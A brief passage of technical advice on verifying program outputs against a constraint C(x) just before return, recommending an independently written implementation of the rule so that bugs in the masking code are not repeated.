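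Checking each answer against C(x) just before the program returns it catches most errors in the code that runs after the mask. The check should use a separately written version of the rule, because reusing the mask's code would repeat any mistakes in it.
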